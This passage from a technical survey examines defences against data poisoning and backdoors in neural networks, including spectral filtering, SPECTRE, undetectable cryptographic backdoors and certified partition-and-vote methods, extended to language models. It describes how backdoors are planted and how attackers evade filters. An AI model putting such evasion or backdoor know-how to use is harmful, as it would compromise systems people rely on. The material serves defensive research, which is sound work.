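The method failed on raw pixels because clean images vary so much that a small trigger does not stand out. It shows more clearly in a trained network, because the trigger predicts the label by itself and training therefore strengthens the features that respond to it. Tran and colleagues also tried robust training methods from the same family as Sever, but these could not reliably detect the poisoned images.

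The proof needs the two groups to be far apart. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the mean features of the clean and the poisoned images in a class, let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share, and suppose that neither group has variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The condition is

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

There is then a cutoff along $v$ with fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean images above it and fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones below it. The variance along a unit vector $u$ is at most $\sigma^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(u\cdot\Delta)^2$, while along $\Delta$ it is at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. Since $v$ has the largest variance, it must point roughly along $\Delta$, with $(v\cdot\Delta)^2\ge\frac23\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many points can lie far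 from their mean, then implies that the cutoff exists.

The two means must be $11\sigma$ apart at $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $24\sigma$ apart at $\varepsilon=0.01$. Tran and colleagues published enough figures to check this condition for two attacks, each with 500 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones.

| | Planes labelled as birds | Cars labelled as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Largest standard deviation of the clean features | 16.9 | 14.4 |
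| Distance between the means | 68 | 81 |
| Distance that the condition requires | 137 | 117 |

Neither attack meets the condition. It is sufficient and not necessary, so the method can still work, but the theorem does not explain why.

It worked in their experiments. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with triggers such as a single coloured pixel and trained a ResNet on it. The table gives four of the results.

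| Target label | Poisoned images added | Triggered images given the target label | Poisoned images left after filtering | Triggered images given the target label after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% |
| Dog | 250 | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% |

Networks trained on clean data gave the target label to between 0.0% and 1.2% of the same triggered images. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. For birds, the filter missed 57 poisoned images, but these were too few to keep the backdoor working. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to make the clean features more varied, the filter still left at most six poisoned images.

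### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports many attacks that this filter misses. With 125 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the backdoor worked on 62.7% of triggered test images without a defence and on 83.4% after filtering, because the filter had deleted clean images instead of poisoned ones.

The direction of largest variance may be unrelated to the poison. Suppose the clean features have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and 5% of the images are poisoned, all at a single point 6 units from the clean mean along the second axis. The total variance is 95 along the first axis and 2.7 along the second. The filter therefore scores images along the first axis, where the poisoned ones lie exactly at the mean.

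Dividing each axis by the standard deviation of the *clean* features, which is called *whitening*, changes the variances to 0.95 and 2.7, and the poison stands out. Ordinary whitening, which uses the standard deviation of all the features, would make both variances 1, and the poison would no longer stand out. So the defender needs the covariance of the clean data without knowing which data are clean. Robust covariance estimation solves this problem. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that without whitening, or with ordinary whitening, filtering can fail to reduce the poisoned share at all.

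SPECTRE uses the covariance estimator of Diakonikolas and colleagues, whose guarantee for normal data needs a sample of order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. With 4,096 features and 5% poison, that is about 6.7 billion images, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 per class. SPECTRE therefore first keeps only the $k$ directions with the largest variance. If $k$ is too small, these directions may miss the poison, and if it is too large, they include some in which the clean features are too irregular for the estimator. With $k$ fixed at 100, SPECTRE removed only 4% of the poison in the worst case. Choosing $k$ separately for each data set raised the worst case to 87%.

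After whitening, each image has a feature vector $h_i$, and its outlier score is

$$\tau_i = \frac{h_i^\top Q\,h_i}{\operatorname{tr} Q}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert-1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix of the whitened features. At $\alpha=0$ this is the squared length of $h_i$ divided by $k$, which treats all directions alike. As $\alpha$ grows, only the direction of largest variance counts. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha=4$, which also catches poison that is spread over a few directions.

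The next table gives the number of poisoned images removed with the same score and three kinds of whitening.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Pixels, a variant that is harder to detect | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| Faint wave pattern | 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |
| Corner marks on correctly labelled images | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

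Robust estimation clearly matters in the first three rows. In all nine tests with pixel triggers, the backdoor worked on at most 0.2% of triggered images after SPECTRE and retraining.

### Features learned from corrupted data

In the theorem about the filter for means, the clean points come from a fixed distribution that the attacker cannot change. Here the attacker's images are part of the training data for the network that computes the features, so the poison influences both the distance between the two means and the variance of the clean features. The separation condition is an assumption about the result of training, and nobody can check it on the data before training.

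Two networks with identical predictions can differ in whether their features meet the separation requirement. Suppose the clean features have variance 1 in every direction, and one hidden ReLU unit is on average 20 higher on poisoned images, which make up 5% of the class. The means are 20 apart, well above the required 11. Dividing the unit's incoming weights and constant by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 changes no predictions, but it leaves the means only 0.2 apart. Whitening would undo the rescaling if the unit survived SPECTRE's first step, which discards directions of low variance. In practice, gradient descent is unlikely to rescale a unit this much.

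*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that poisoned and clean examples separate in feature space across many known attacks, but also showed that a backdoor can work without this separation. The separation can also depend on the layer. *FLARE* (2024) plotted the features of networks trained on 10% poisoned data. For one version of the BadNets attack, the poisoned images were separated from the clean ones in shallow and middle layers, but much less so in deep ones. For another attack, WaNet, they were hardly separated in most layers. These two-dimensional t-SNE plots distort distances, so they are weaker evidence than a failed defence.

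### Filters tested by attackers who expect them

*Data sanitisation*, or filtering out suspicious examples before training, has trouble with deliberate attacks even without learned features. A test with linear support vector machines covered five common filters, which removed examples that were far from the centre of their class, far out along the line between the class centres, far from their nearest neighbours, outside the main directions of variation, or badly fitted by a first model. The attacker could add 3% poisoned examples, and each filter deleted 5% of each class, enough in principle to remove all the poison.

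Older attacks, which did not account for filters, failed, but attacks designed to pass the filters raised the test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on a set of film reviews. The attacker in these tests knew the training data, the test data and the training procedure. Without the test data, the strongest attack on the emails raised the error to 19.0% instead of 23.7%. Stronger regularisation, which limits how much any one example can change the model, often increased the error because the model then fitted the clean data less well too.

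These figures come from linear models, and the attacks rely on training that finds the global minimum, so they may work less well on a deep network. The attacks were also less effective on two easier image data sets. But the tests show that a filter that stops attackers who ignore it may still fail against attackers who expect it.

### Rare examples and outliers

A filter can only measure whether a point is unusual, not whether it comes from the wrong distribution. A photograph of a rare dog breed is unusual but comes from the right distribution, so deleting it removes useful training data.

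Discarding a good value does little harm in classical problems. For example, if we drop one good measurement of a length, the others still estimate the same length. Discarding a good example can do more harm when we train a neural network, because the only picture of a rare breed may be the only data from which the network can learn that breed's label.

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) calculates how much fitting rare examples reduces error when each class consists of many subgroups, a few common and most rare. Suppose a subgroup appears exactly once among $n$ training examples. If its true frequency is around $1/n$, learning its label reduces future error by about $1/n$. If it is far rarer, learning its label barely reduces the error. These cases cannot be distinguished from one example, so a learner has to fit both kinds to achieve the lowest error.

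Let $\alpha$ be the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. For correctly labelled data, Feldman proves that the expected error is at least the lowest possible error plus $\tau_1$ times the expected number of these single examples that the trained model gets wrong, where

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathrm{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathrm{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

is the average frequency of a subgroup that has appeared once. Take 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups, with the $i$-th most common subgroup having a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Then $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. With ten classes, a model that merely guesses their labels is wrong nine times out of ten, which adds $0.47\times0.17\times0.9$, or about 7 percentage points, to an error that could have been about 15%.

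The argument also applies to wrong labels. If a subgroup has only one training example and its recorded label is still the most likely one, the learner should fit that label, even though some such labels will be wrong. In a common subgroup, the other examples reveal a wrong label, so this reason for fitting it does not apply. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, concludes that mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare subgroups are statistically indistinguishable during training, so filtering out the mislabelled ones risks removing the useful ones too.

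As evidence, Feldman cites *differentially private* training, which strictly limits the effect of any one example. It reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.2% for ordinary training, and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8%. Private training also adds noise, so the missing rare examples may not explain the whole gap. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments by Feldman and Zhang on images and by Zheng and Jiang on text give more direct support. The same survey warns that memorising errors may do harm when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model may also benefit from rare examples by combining what it memorised from several of them.

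With an expected 250 poisoned images per class, the spectral-signature algorithm as written deletes 375 images from every class, including the nine that contain no poison. Overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, but an average over common types of image would not reveal the loss of a rare type.

### When a backdoor is an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data, no method can tell a backdoor from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left all the labels correct. The trained network tended to label other things with hats as cats. Each picture is plausible, and the same collection could have come from people who like to photograph cats in hats.

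ImageNet contains triggers that nobody planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a network classify the picture as "tennis ball". If the same data can arise with and without an attacker, no calculation on the data can distinguish the two cases. The same reasoning applies to the worst bias of the median.

Every defence must therefore assume something. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume separation in feature space, and other defences assume that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the backdoor is the *strongest* feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be the network's average margin in favour of the recorded label, on held-out examples with a given feature, when $k$ training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is

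$$s(k) = g(k+1)-g(k),$$

the effect of one more example. An effective backdoor must have a large $s(k)$ somewhere, because $g$ starts low and ends high. If some natural feature is stronger, it would itself make a better trigger, so they see no reason for a defence to prefer the planted one. A user who wants to recognise tennis balls might disagree.

To estimate strength without knowing the feature, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear formula for how each training image affects the network's output on every other training image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly support one another and deleted the top 10%. The table shows the percentage of triggered images that the retrained network labelled *correctly*, so higher is better.

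| Attack and poisoned share of the data | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% | 19.9 | 31.0 | 20.2 | 85.1 |
| False labels, another attack, 1.5% | 49.6 | 78.2 | 45.3 | 84.1 |
| Correct labels, 5% | 41.9 | 85.6 | 51.2 | 84.8 |
| Correct labels, simpler version, 10% | 52.1 | 71.9 | 52.3 | 84.7 |

The deletions lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points in these four tests. A defence that assumes poisoned examples do not help with clean ones did about as well on the first three attacks, but reached only 71.3% on the fourth.

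SPECTRE's results here are far worse than in Hayase and colleagues' tests, although Khaddaj and colleagues used the published code. The two sets of tests used different networks, triggers and amounts of poison. A share of 1.5% is 750 images, while Hayase and colleagues' main tests used at most 500. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also reports that SPECTRE cannot defend against strong attacks with more poisoned images.

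The strongest-feature assumption can fail for the same reason. In a test with 5% poison and false labels, each random half of the data contained so many triggered images that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. A randomly chosen poisoned image had a higher estimated strength than a randomly chosen clean one only 61% of the time. Training on random 30% samples of the data instead raised this to 99%. A defender who does not know how much poison there is would have to try several sample sizes and train thousands of networks for each.

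### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography sets a stricter limit. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if secure digital signatures exist, whoever trains a model can add a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model. The backdoor changes the model's answer only on inputs that contain a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the secret key. They also proved that in certain simple models, which train only a last layer on top of random features, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who inspects all the weights. This second proof assumes that a standard problem in lattice-based cryptography is hard and that the attacker chooses the supposedly random features.

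In both cases the attacker builds the model. Someone who only contributes training images has much less control, and the theorem does not show that gradient descent on poisoned data would produce such a backdoor. The theorem does rule out a general backdoor test for models bought from an untrusted supplier.

A defender may still be able to remove a backdoor without finding it, as *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proposes. Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is a linear function of the input $x$, and the model $g$ computes it correctly except on a few triggered inputs. The defender draws a random vector $r$ and uses $g(x+r)-g(r)$ as the answer. If $r is spread widely enough, neither $x+r$ nor $r$ is likely to contain the trigger, and the difference then equals the correct answer at $x$ because the function is linear. This method depends on knowing that the correct function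 is linear, and nobody knows a comparable rule for the labels of photographs.

### Comparison with trusted examples

Recent work also uses signals other than an example's position in feature space. *TraceGuard* (2026) filters poisoned data by how closely the rankings from different features agree. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares each new input with a small set of trusted examples, without using feature space.

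Their method samples random parameter settings near the trained network, a technique Kreer and colleagues introduced for influence functions. For each setting, it records the loss on the trusted examples and on the new input, using the network's own prediction as the new input's label. If the network handles the input the same way as some trusted examples, these losses tend to rise and fall together, so a low correlation is a warning sign.

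The linear model with a mark shows why this can work. No trusted example contains the mark, so changing the weight on the mark can greatly change the loss on a marked input without changing the loss on any trusted example. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor in a network must likewise depend mostly on directions in which the trusted loss is flat, because otherwise it would reduce ordinary accuracy.

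In tests on image classifiers, with seven attacks, four data sets and a poisoning rate of 5%, the method averaged 0.93 on a scale that combines stopping the attack with keeping accuracy on clean inputs. The next best method averaged 0.83. On language models, the method rated a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one at least 98% of the time for each type of backdoor, even when an attacker had disguised the internal features.

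The method needs trusted examples but no training data, and it flags inputs to a finished model rather than finding the poisoned training examples. In preliminary tests it also flagged inputs unlike anything in the training distribution. It could therefore wrongly flag a rare but valid input unless the trusted set included something similar.

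## Which guarantees do hold for neural networks, and what do they cost?

The breakdown theorems for neural networks assume that training finds the global minimum, while the proofs for robust aggregation guarantee only that training reaches a stationary point. A few results guarantee that the training algorithm reaches a good solution, but only for very simple networks. Another line of work treats training as a black box and proves that a given number of bad examples cannot change a given prediction. This works for any kind of network, but it lowers accuracy and takes more computing time.

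### Recovering a single filter

Karmakar, Mukherjee and Papamarkou (2023), in *Depth-2 neural networks under a data-poisoning attack*, study networks of the form

$$f_w(x) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \sigma(w\cdot A_i x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function or a close relative. If each fixed matrix $A_i$ picks out one patch of the input, this is a convolutional layer with a single filter $w$, followed by an average over the $k$ patches. The correct outputs come from the same network with a true filter $w^*$. With probability $\beta$, an attacker adds an error of at most $\theta$ to an output before the learner sees it.

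The training method resembles gradient descent but leaves out the derivative of the ReLU. For a single unit, each step adds a multiple of the average of $(v_i - f_w(x_i))\,x_i$ to the filter $w$, where $v_i$ is the recorded output. An example for which the unit outputs zero has no effect in ordinary gradient descent, but here it still changes $w$ if its recorded output is not zero.

The proof assumes that $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely and that very long inputs are rare enough. Then, for any $\epsilon$ larger than $\theta/\sqrt{\delta c}$, training brings $w$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $w^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The constant $c$ depends on the data and on $\beta$, and it must be positive.

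A single neuron, $\max(0, w\cdot x)$, is a special case. If its $n$ inputs are independent and normal with standard deviation $s$, then

$$c = \frac{s}{\sqrt2\,\beta}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\Gamma((n+1)/2)} - 1 \;\approx\; \frac{s}{\beta\sqrt n} - 1 .$$

If $n=100$, $s=1$, and the attacker alters 5% of the outputs by up to 0.1, then $c$ is about 1 and the learned weights are within 0.32 of the true ones with probability at least 90%. The guarantee disappears when the attacker can alter about 10% of the outputs, or about 1.8% when $n=3{,}072$. Larger input values raise this limit, because an error of fixed size matters less when the outputs are larger. With $s=20$ and $n=100$, the guarantee holds even if the attacker alters every output.

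In the worst case, no method can do much better. An attacker allowed to alter every output by a large enough amount can replace the outputs with those of a different filter, and the data then look exactly like clean data from that filter. A similar argument gave the worst-case bias of the median.

Karmakar and colleagues simulated filters of 25 weights applied to 10 patches. Their method recovered the filter faster and more accurately than stochastic gradient descent, even for inputs with tails too heavy for the theorem. But ResNet-18 has many filters in many layers, and nobody knows of a network that generates the correct labels for photographs. The theorem also requires clean inputs and a limit on the size of every error, so it would not cover the length recorded as 1000.

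### Width as a weakness

Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a binary classifier, a two-layer ReLU network with $m$ hidden units. Training uses each example once and updates the first layer, while the second-layer weights stay at random values of $+1$ or $-1$. All input vectors have length 1.

For each input, the gradient of the untrained network's output with respect to its weights gives a list of features. The main assumption is that, for an infinitely wide network, some linear classifier on these features separates the two classes with a margin $\gamma>0$.

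Suppose an attacker alters training images but not their labels, and let $S$ be the total length of all the changes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee holds if

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^8} \;\le\; m \;\le\; \frac{n}{\gamma^4 S^2} .$$

The error rate on clean data, averaged over training steps, is then at most of order $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt n)$. The width $m$ has an upper limit because the proof's bound on the effect of a changed image grows with $\sqrt m$.

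For $\gamma=0.1$ and 50,000 images, the lower limit on width is 100 million hidden units. The upper and lower limits on width are compatible only if $S$ is at most $\gamma^2\sqrt n$, or about 2.2. The theorem also limits the change to each image to about $\gamma/\sqrt d$, which is 0.0018 for an image of CIFAR-10's size. An attacker could alter about 1,200 images, each by 0.2% of its length. The constants could shift these figures a lot. A second version of the theorem allows even smaller changes, but to every image, and a third allows random label flips on the order of $\sqrt n$, which is about 220 here. Both also limit the width from above and below.

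Wang and colleagues also trained convolutional networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With clean training data, wider networks were always more accurate. With each of the three kinds of poisoning, accuracy on clean test images rose with width, levelled off, and then fell.

The theorem's upper limit on width may only reflect a weakness of the proof, so the theorem does not prove that very wide networks fail. Arpit and colleagues had found that larger networks did better when noise replaced some of the training images, so the effect of size seems to depend on the kind of corruption. The guarantee also covers only average error, which a backdoor can leave unchanged.

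### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain a certificate for each prediction without analysing training at all:

1. Assign each training example to one of $k$ parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself, such as the sum of its pixel values modulo $k$.
2. Train one network on each part, with a fixed random seed and the examples in a fixed order.
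3. For a new input, let the $k$ networks vote, and break ties by a fixed rule.

Inserting or deleting one example changes one part and therefore at most one network. If the rule instead cut a list of images into consecutive blocks, one insertion near the start would shift images between all the later blocks.

Suppose 250 networks vote on a picture, with 160 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 30 for other labels. At worst, each inserted or deleted example turns one vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", which reduces the lead by 2. After 50 such changes the vote is tied at 110 each. So 50 changes cannot alter the answer if ties go to "cat", and 49 cannot if ties go to "dog". This is about 0.1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the certificate covers

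$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Replacing an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so 50 changes cover only 25 replaced images.

The proof does not require identifiable parameters, a global minimum or any assumption about the clean data. It holds even if each network fits every wrong label in its part of the training data, and even if the attacker knows everything about the training procedure and can insert any images.

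The defender does not need a clean copy of the data either. If the networks trained on the suspect data vote 160 to 60, and those data differ from the clean data by at most 49 insertions and deletions, training on the clean data would have produced the same answer. This also holds for a picture that contains a backdoor trigger. However, the certificate does not show that the answer is correct.

### The price in accuracy

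With 250 networks, each trains on only about 200 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for CIFAR-10, MNIST and a set of 39,209 images of German traffic signs. The last column is the number of insertions and deletions for which at least half of the test images are both correctly labelled and certified.

| Data | Networks | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
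|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The vote of 160 to 60 was thus unusually clear. Using more networks raises the largest possible certificate, $k/2$, but makes each network less accurate. On CIFAR-10 the loss of accuracy matters more, and with 1,000 networks the vote is wrong on more than half the images even without an attack.

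A single ResNet-50 trained on all of CIFAR-10 reached 95.8% accuracy in the experiments on label noise. A certificate against nine changes therefore lowers accuracy by about 26 percentage points, although part of this gap comes from the smaller networks used for voting. The backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 that SPECTRE was built to stop used at least 125 poisoned images, far more than nine.

The count is somewhat pessimistic because it allows a different nine changes for each test image, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them.

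Much less accuracy is lost if the attacker can change only labels. All the networks can then share features learned from all the images without labels, and only the labels need to be split among the networks. With 250 networks, this version reached 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the median certificate covered 124 changed labels. With 1,000 networks, accuracy was 89.0% and the median certificate covered 392 changed labels. These certificates do not apply if the attacker can alter the training images, even by a single pixel.

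*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the general version by using each example to train several networks in a fixed pattern. A later method, Run-off Election, adds a second round of voting.

The computing time can be moderate. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They divided the width of each layer by $\sqrt k$, because the computation in most layers grows with the square of the width. Training 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. Labelling the 50,000 validation images took 78 seconds with the 16 networks and 14 seconds with the wide one. But 16 networks can never certify a prediction against more than eight changes to the training set, which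 contains 1.28 million images.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Better ways of splitting and voting might not help much. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if even the best learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict an input's label accurately, no defence trained on $N$ examples can tolerate more than order $N/n$ insertions and deletions for that input.

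Intuitively, if $N/n$ of the $N$ examples are bad, then $n$ examples drawn at random contain one bad example on average, so they may not be enough for a learner that needs $n$ good examples to learn the task.

They prove the conjecture for three artificial problems. In one of them, there are $m$ possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the only way to learn a label is to see it. A learner needs about $m$ random examples to see a particular input. In a training set of $N$ examples, that input appears about $N/m$ times, and an attacker who changes those copies controls what the learner predicts for it. With 50,000 examples and 1,000 inputs, the attacker has to change about 50 copies. The rare dog breed with 50 pictures in CIFAR-10 was vulnerable for the same reason.

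In another problem, the learner can already sort inputs into $k$ groups and only needs to learn each group's label. This takes about $k$ examples, and changing about $1/k$ of the data is enough to defeat any defence. In the third problem, each class is a normal distribution with an unknown centre. All three proofs exclude learners that ignore the training labels, since poisoning cannot make a learner that always answers "cat" misclassify a picture of a cat.

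If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The method splits the data into $N/n$ parts of $n$ examples each. If the correct label leads by a share $\Delta$ of the votes, the certificate covers about $\Delta N/(2n)$ changes, which is of the same order as the limit. For CIFAR-10 in 50 parts of 1,000 images, a lead of 36% gives the 9 changes in the table.

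A stronger defence then requires a learner that needs less data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* tests this with automatic data augmentation, in which networks train on altered copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, these networks needed half as much data for the same accuracy, so the training set could be split into twice as many parts, and the certificates roughly doubled. On traffic signs they more than tripled. Pretraining on trusted data should also help, because it reduces the amount of data the learner then needs.

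The conjecture also allows the tolerable number of bad examples to grow in proportion to the data. Ordinary training does not achieve this for backdoors, since 250 documents were enough to implant one at every scale Souly and colleagues tested. Voting achieves it if the parts stay the same size, but then the number of networks must also grow with the data.

The conjecture remains unproved for realistic image problems. It also leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't rule out a defence several times better than voting.

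### Adding noise to the training data

*Randomised smoothing* uses random changes to hide an attacker's changes. With two labels, we could flip each training label with probability $q$, train a model, repeat this many times, and take the most common prediction.

If the attacker changes one label, the probability of any set of noisy labels changes by a factor of at most $(1-q)/q$. For $q=0.4$ this factor is 1.5. Suppose that 99.9% of the models trained on noisy labels predict "cat". After $r$ changed labels, the fraction predicting "dog" is at most $0.001\times1.5^r$. This fraction stays below one half up to $r=15$, so 15 changed labels cannot alter the answer. But each model has to learn from data in which 40% of the labels are wrong.

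Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues developed this method in 2020. They used a linear classifier on fixed features, which let them calculate the result of averaging over all possible label flips without training thousands of models. According to Levine and Feizi, the method certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 changed labels, compared with 392 for voting. On MNIST its accuracy was below 60% even without an attack.

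Adding noise to the images instead of the labels gives certificates that cover only very small changes. Levine and Feizi report that for 13,007 images of two digits, the largest certificate covered a total change of two pixels across the training set. For deep networks, these certificates are also only probabilistic, because one can train only a finite number of noisy models.

### Kernels and exact certificates

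A very wide network can fit its training data while its parameters hardly move from their starting values. Its predictions then stay close to those of a linear model on the gradient features from Wang, Mianjy and Arora's assumption, and a linear model is much easier to certify than a network. The function that compares two inputs by these features is called the *neural tangent kernel*.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses this kernel to certify graph neural networks, which classify connected items, against wrong labels. The certificates are exact for the linear model, but the linear model matches the network exactly only when the network is infinitely wide. For a real network, the guarantee depends on how closely the linear model approximates the network.

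Their own method avoids this approximation by expressing the attacker's choices, every step of gradient descent and the final test as one optimisation problem with both continuous and yes-or-no variables. The solution is the worst possible attack on that training run, so the certificate cannot be improved. However, problems of this type are NP-hard in general, and the experiments succeeded only for small linear models.

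### Following every possible training run

An approach that needs less computation is to calculate a range for each parameter that contains every value an attacker could produce. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced this for standard training, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended it.

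At the start of training, each parameter's range is a single number. At every step, the method bounds each example's gradient over all parameter values in the current ranges, allows for the worst the attacker could do with $n$ examples, and widens the ranges accordingly. After training, it computes the lowest and highest score a test input could get for each label. If the lowest score for one label exceeds the highest score for every other label, the method certifies the prediction. The certificate applies only to the given starting parameters and order of the data.

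The ranges can grow much faster than the real effect of the attack. Suppose we estimate a mean with the step $\theta\leftarrow\theta-0.1(\theta-\bar x)$, and an attacker can add up to 0.01 to the gradient in either direction at every step. If the range of $\theta$ has width $w$, the true range after the next step has width $0.9w+0.002$, because each step pulls $\theta$ towards $\bar x$. Simple interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $\theta$ as independent, which gives a width of $1.1w+0.002$.

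| Steps | True width | Width from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 276 |

*Abstract Gradient Training* reports that useful guarantees often required large batches or few passes through the data, and that the bounds became weaker as networks grew wider or deeper. More exact calculations give tighter bounds but take far longer. For a model with 10 parameters, 128 data points and one wrong label, interval arithmetic took 2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 340. An exact calculation reduced this to 15 but took 54 minutes.

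On MNIST, the paper certified a network against wrong labels after reducing each image to 32 numbers. This took a few seconds. A vote of 3,000 networks took about 20 hours but gave stronger certificates at every number of wrong labels.

The largest tests fine-tuned only the last layers of a pretrained network. One trained a small convolutional network to recognise abnormal retinal scans, with 6,000 images in each batch. The guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the network without fine-tuning only when at least 600 labels per batch were wrong. When the attacker could also alter test images, a change of 0.009 per pixel brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50%, even with clean training data.

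### Certificates for language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends partition-and-vote to language models, which produce one token at a time, with each token depending on the earlier ones. The models therefore have to vote on each token before any of them can continue, and the certificate for a sentence is the smallest certificate among its tokens.

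Many changes to a text are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also certify that an attacker cannot produce one *particular* harmful output. Forcing a particular output takes more poison than just changing the output. In the vote of 160 to 60, about 50 changed votes can make "dog" win, but to make a label with no votes win, the attacker has to move 81 votes to it from "cat", for a result of 81 to 79.

In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of an assistant using software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on each part. For the median test request, an attacker would need at least 249 poisoned examples (0.5% of the data) to make the assistant call a chosen wrong tool. This is almost the maximum possible with 500 models.

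The vote chose the correct tool for 67% of requests, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The certificates therefore also cover many wrong answers. Responding to one request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on a single graphics processor, although running all the models in parallel would avoid most of the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

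The certificates were much weaker for preference data, which consist of pairs of answers labeled with the one people preferred. Here Ghitu and Wicker used 20 copies of each model. The table shows how often the guarantee for the first token of the answer held against nine poisoned examples. In the last column, the attacker must use the same nine examples against 100 requests at once, so the guarantee covers a share of the requests and not any particular one.

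| Model | No change to the token, simple vote | No change to the token, run-off vote | No chosen harmful token, simple vote | No chosen harmful token, 100 requests together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 45.5% | 62.0% | 54.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 9.6% | 42.4% | 26.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 22.5% | 53.9% | 38.6% | 92.6% |

The guarantee against any change covers only the first few tokens of an answer. Against a single poisoned example, it covered the first six tokens on average with simple voting and the first eight with run-off voting. Against nine poisoned examples, it covered about one token or less.

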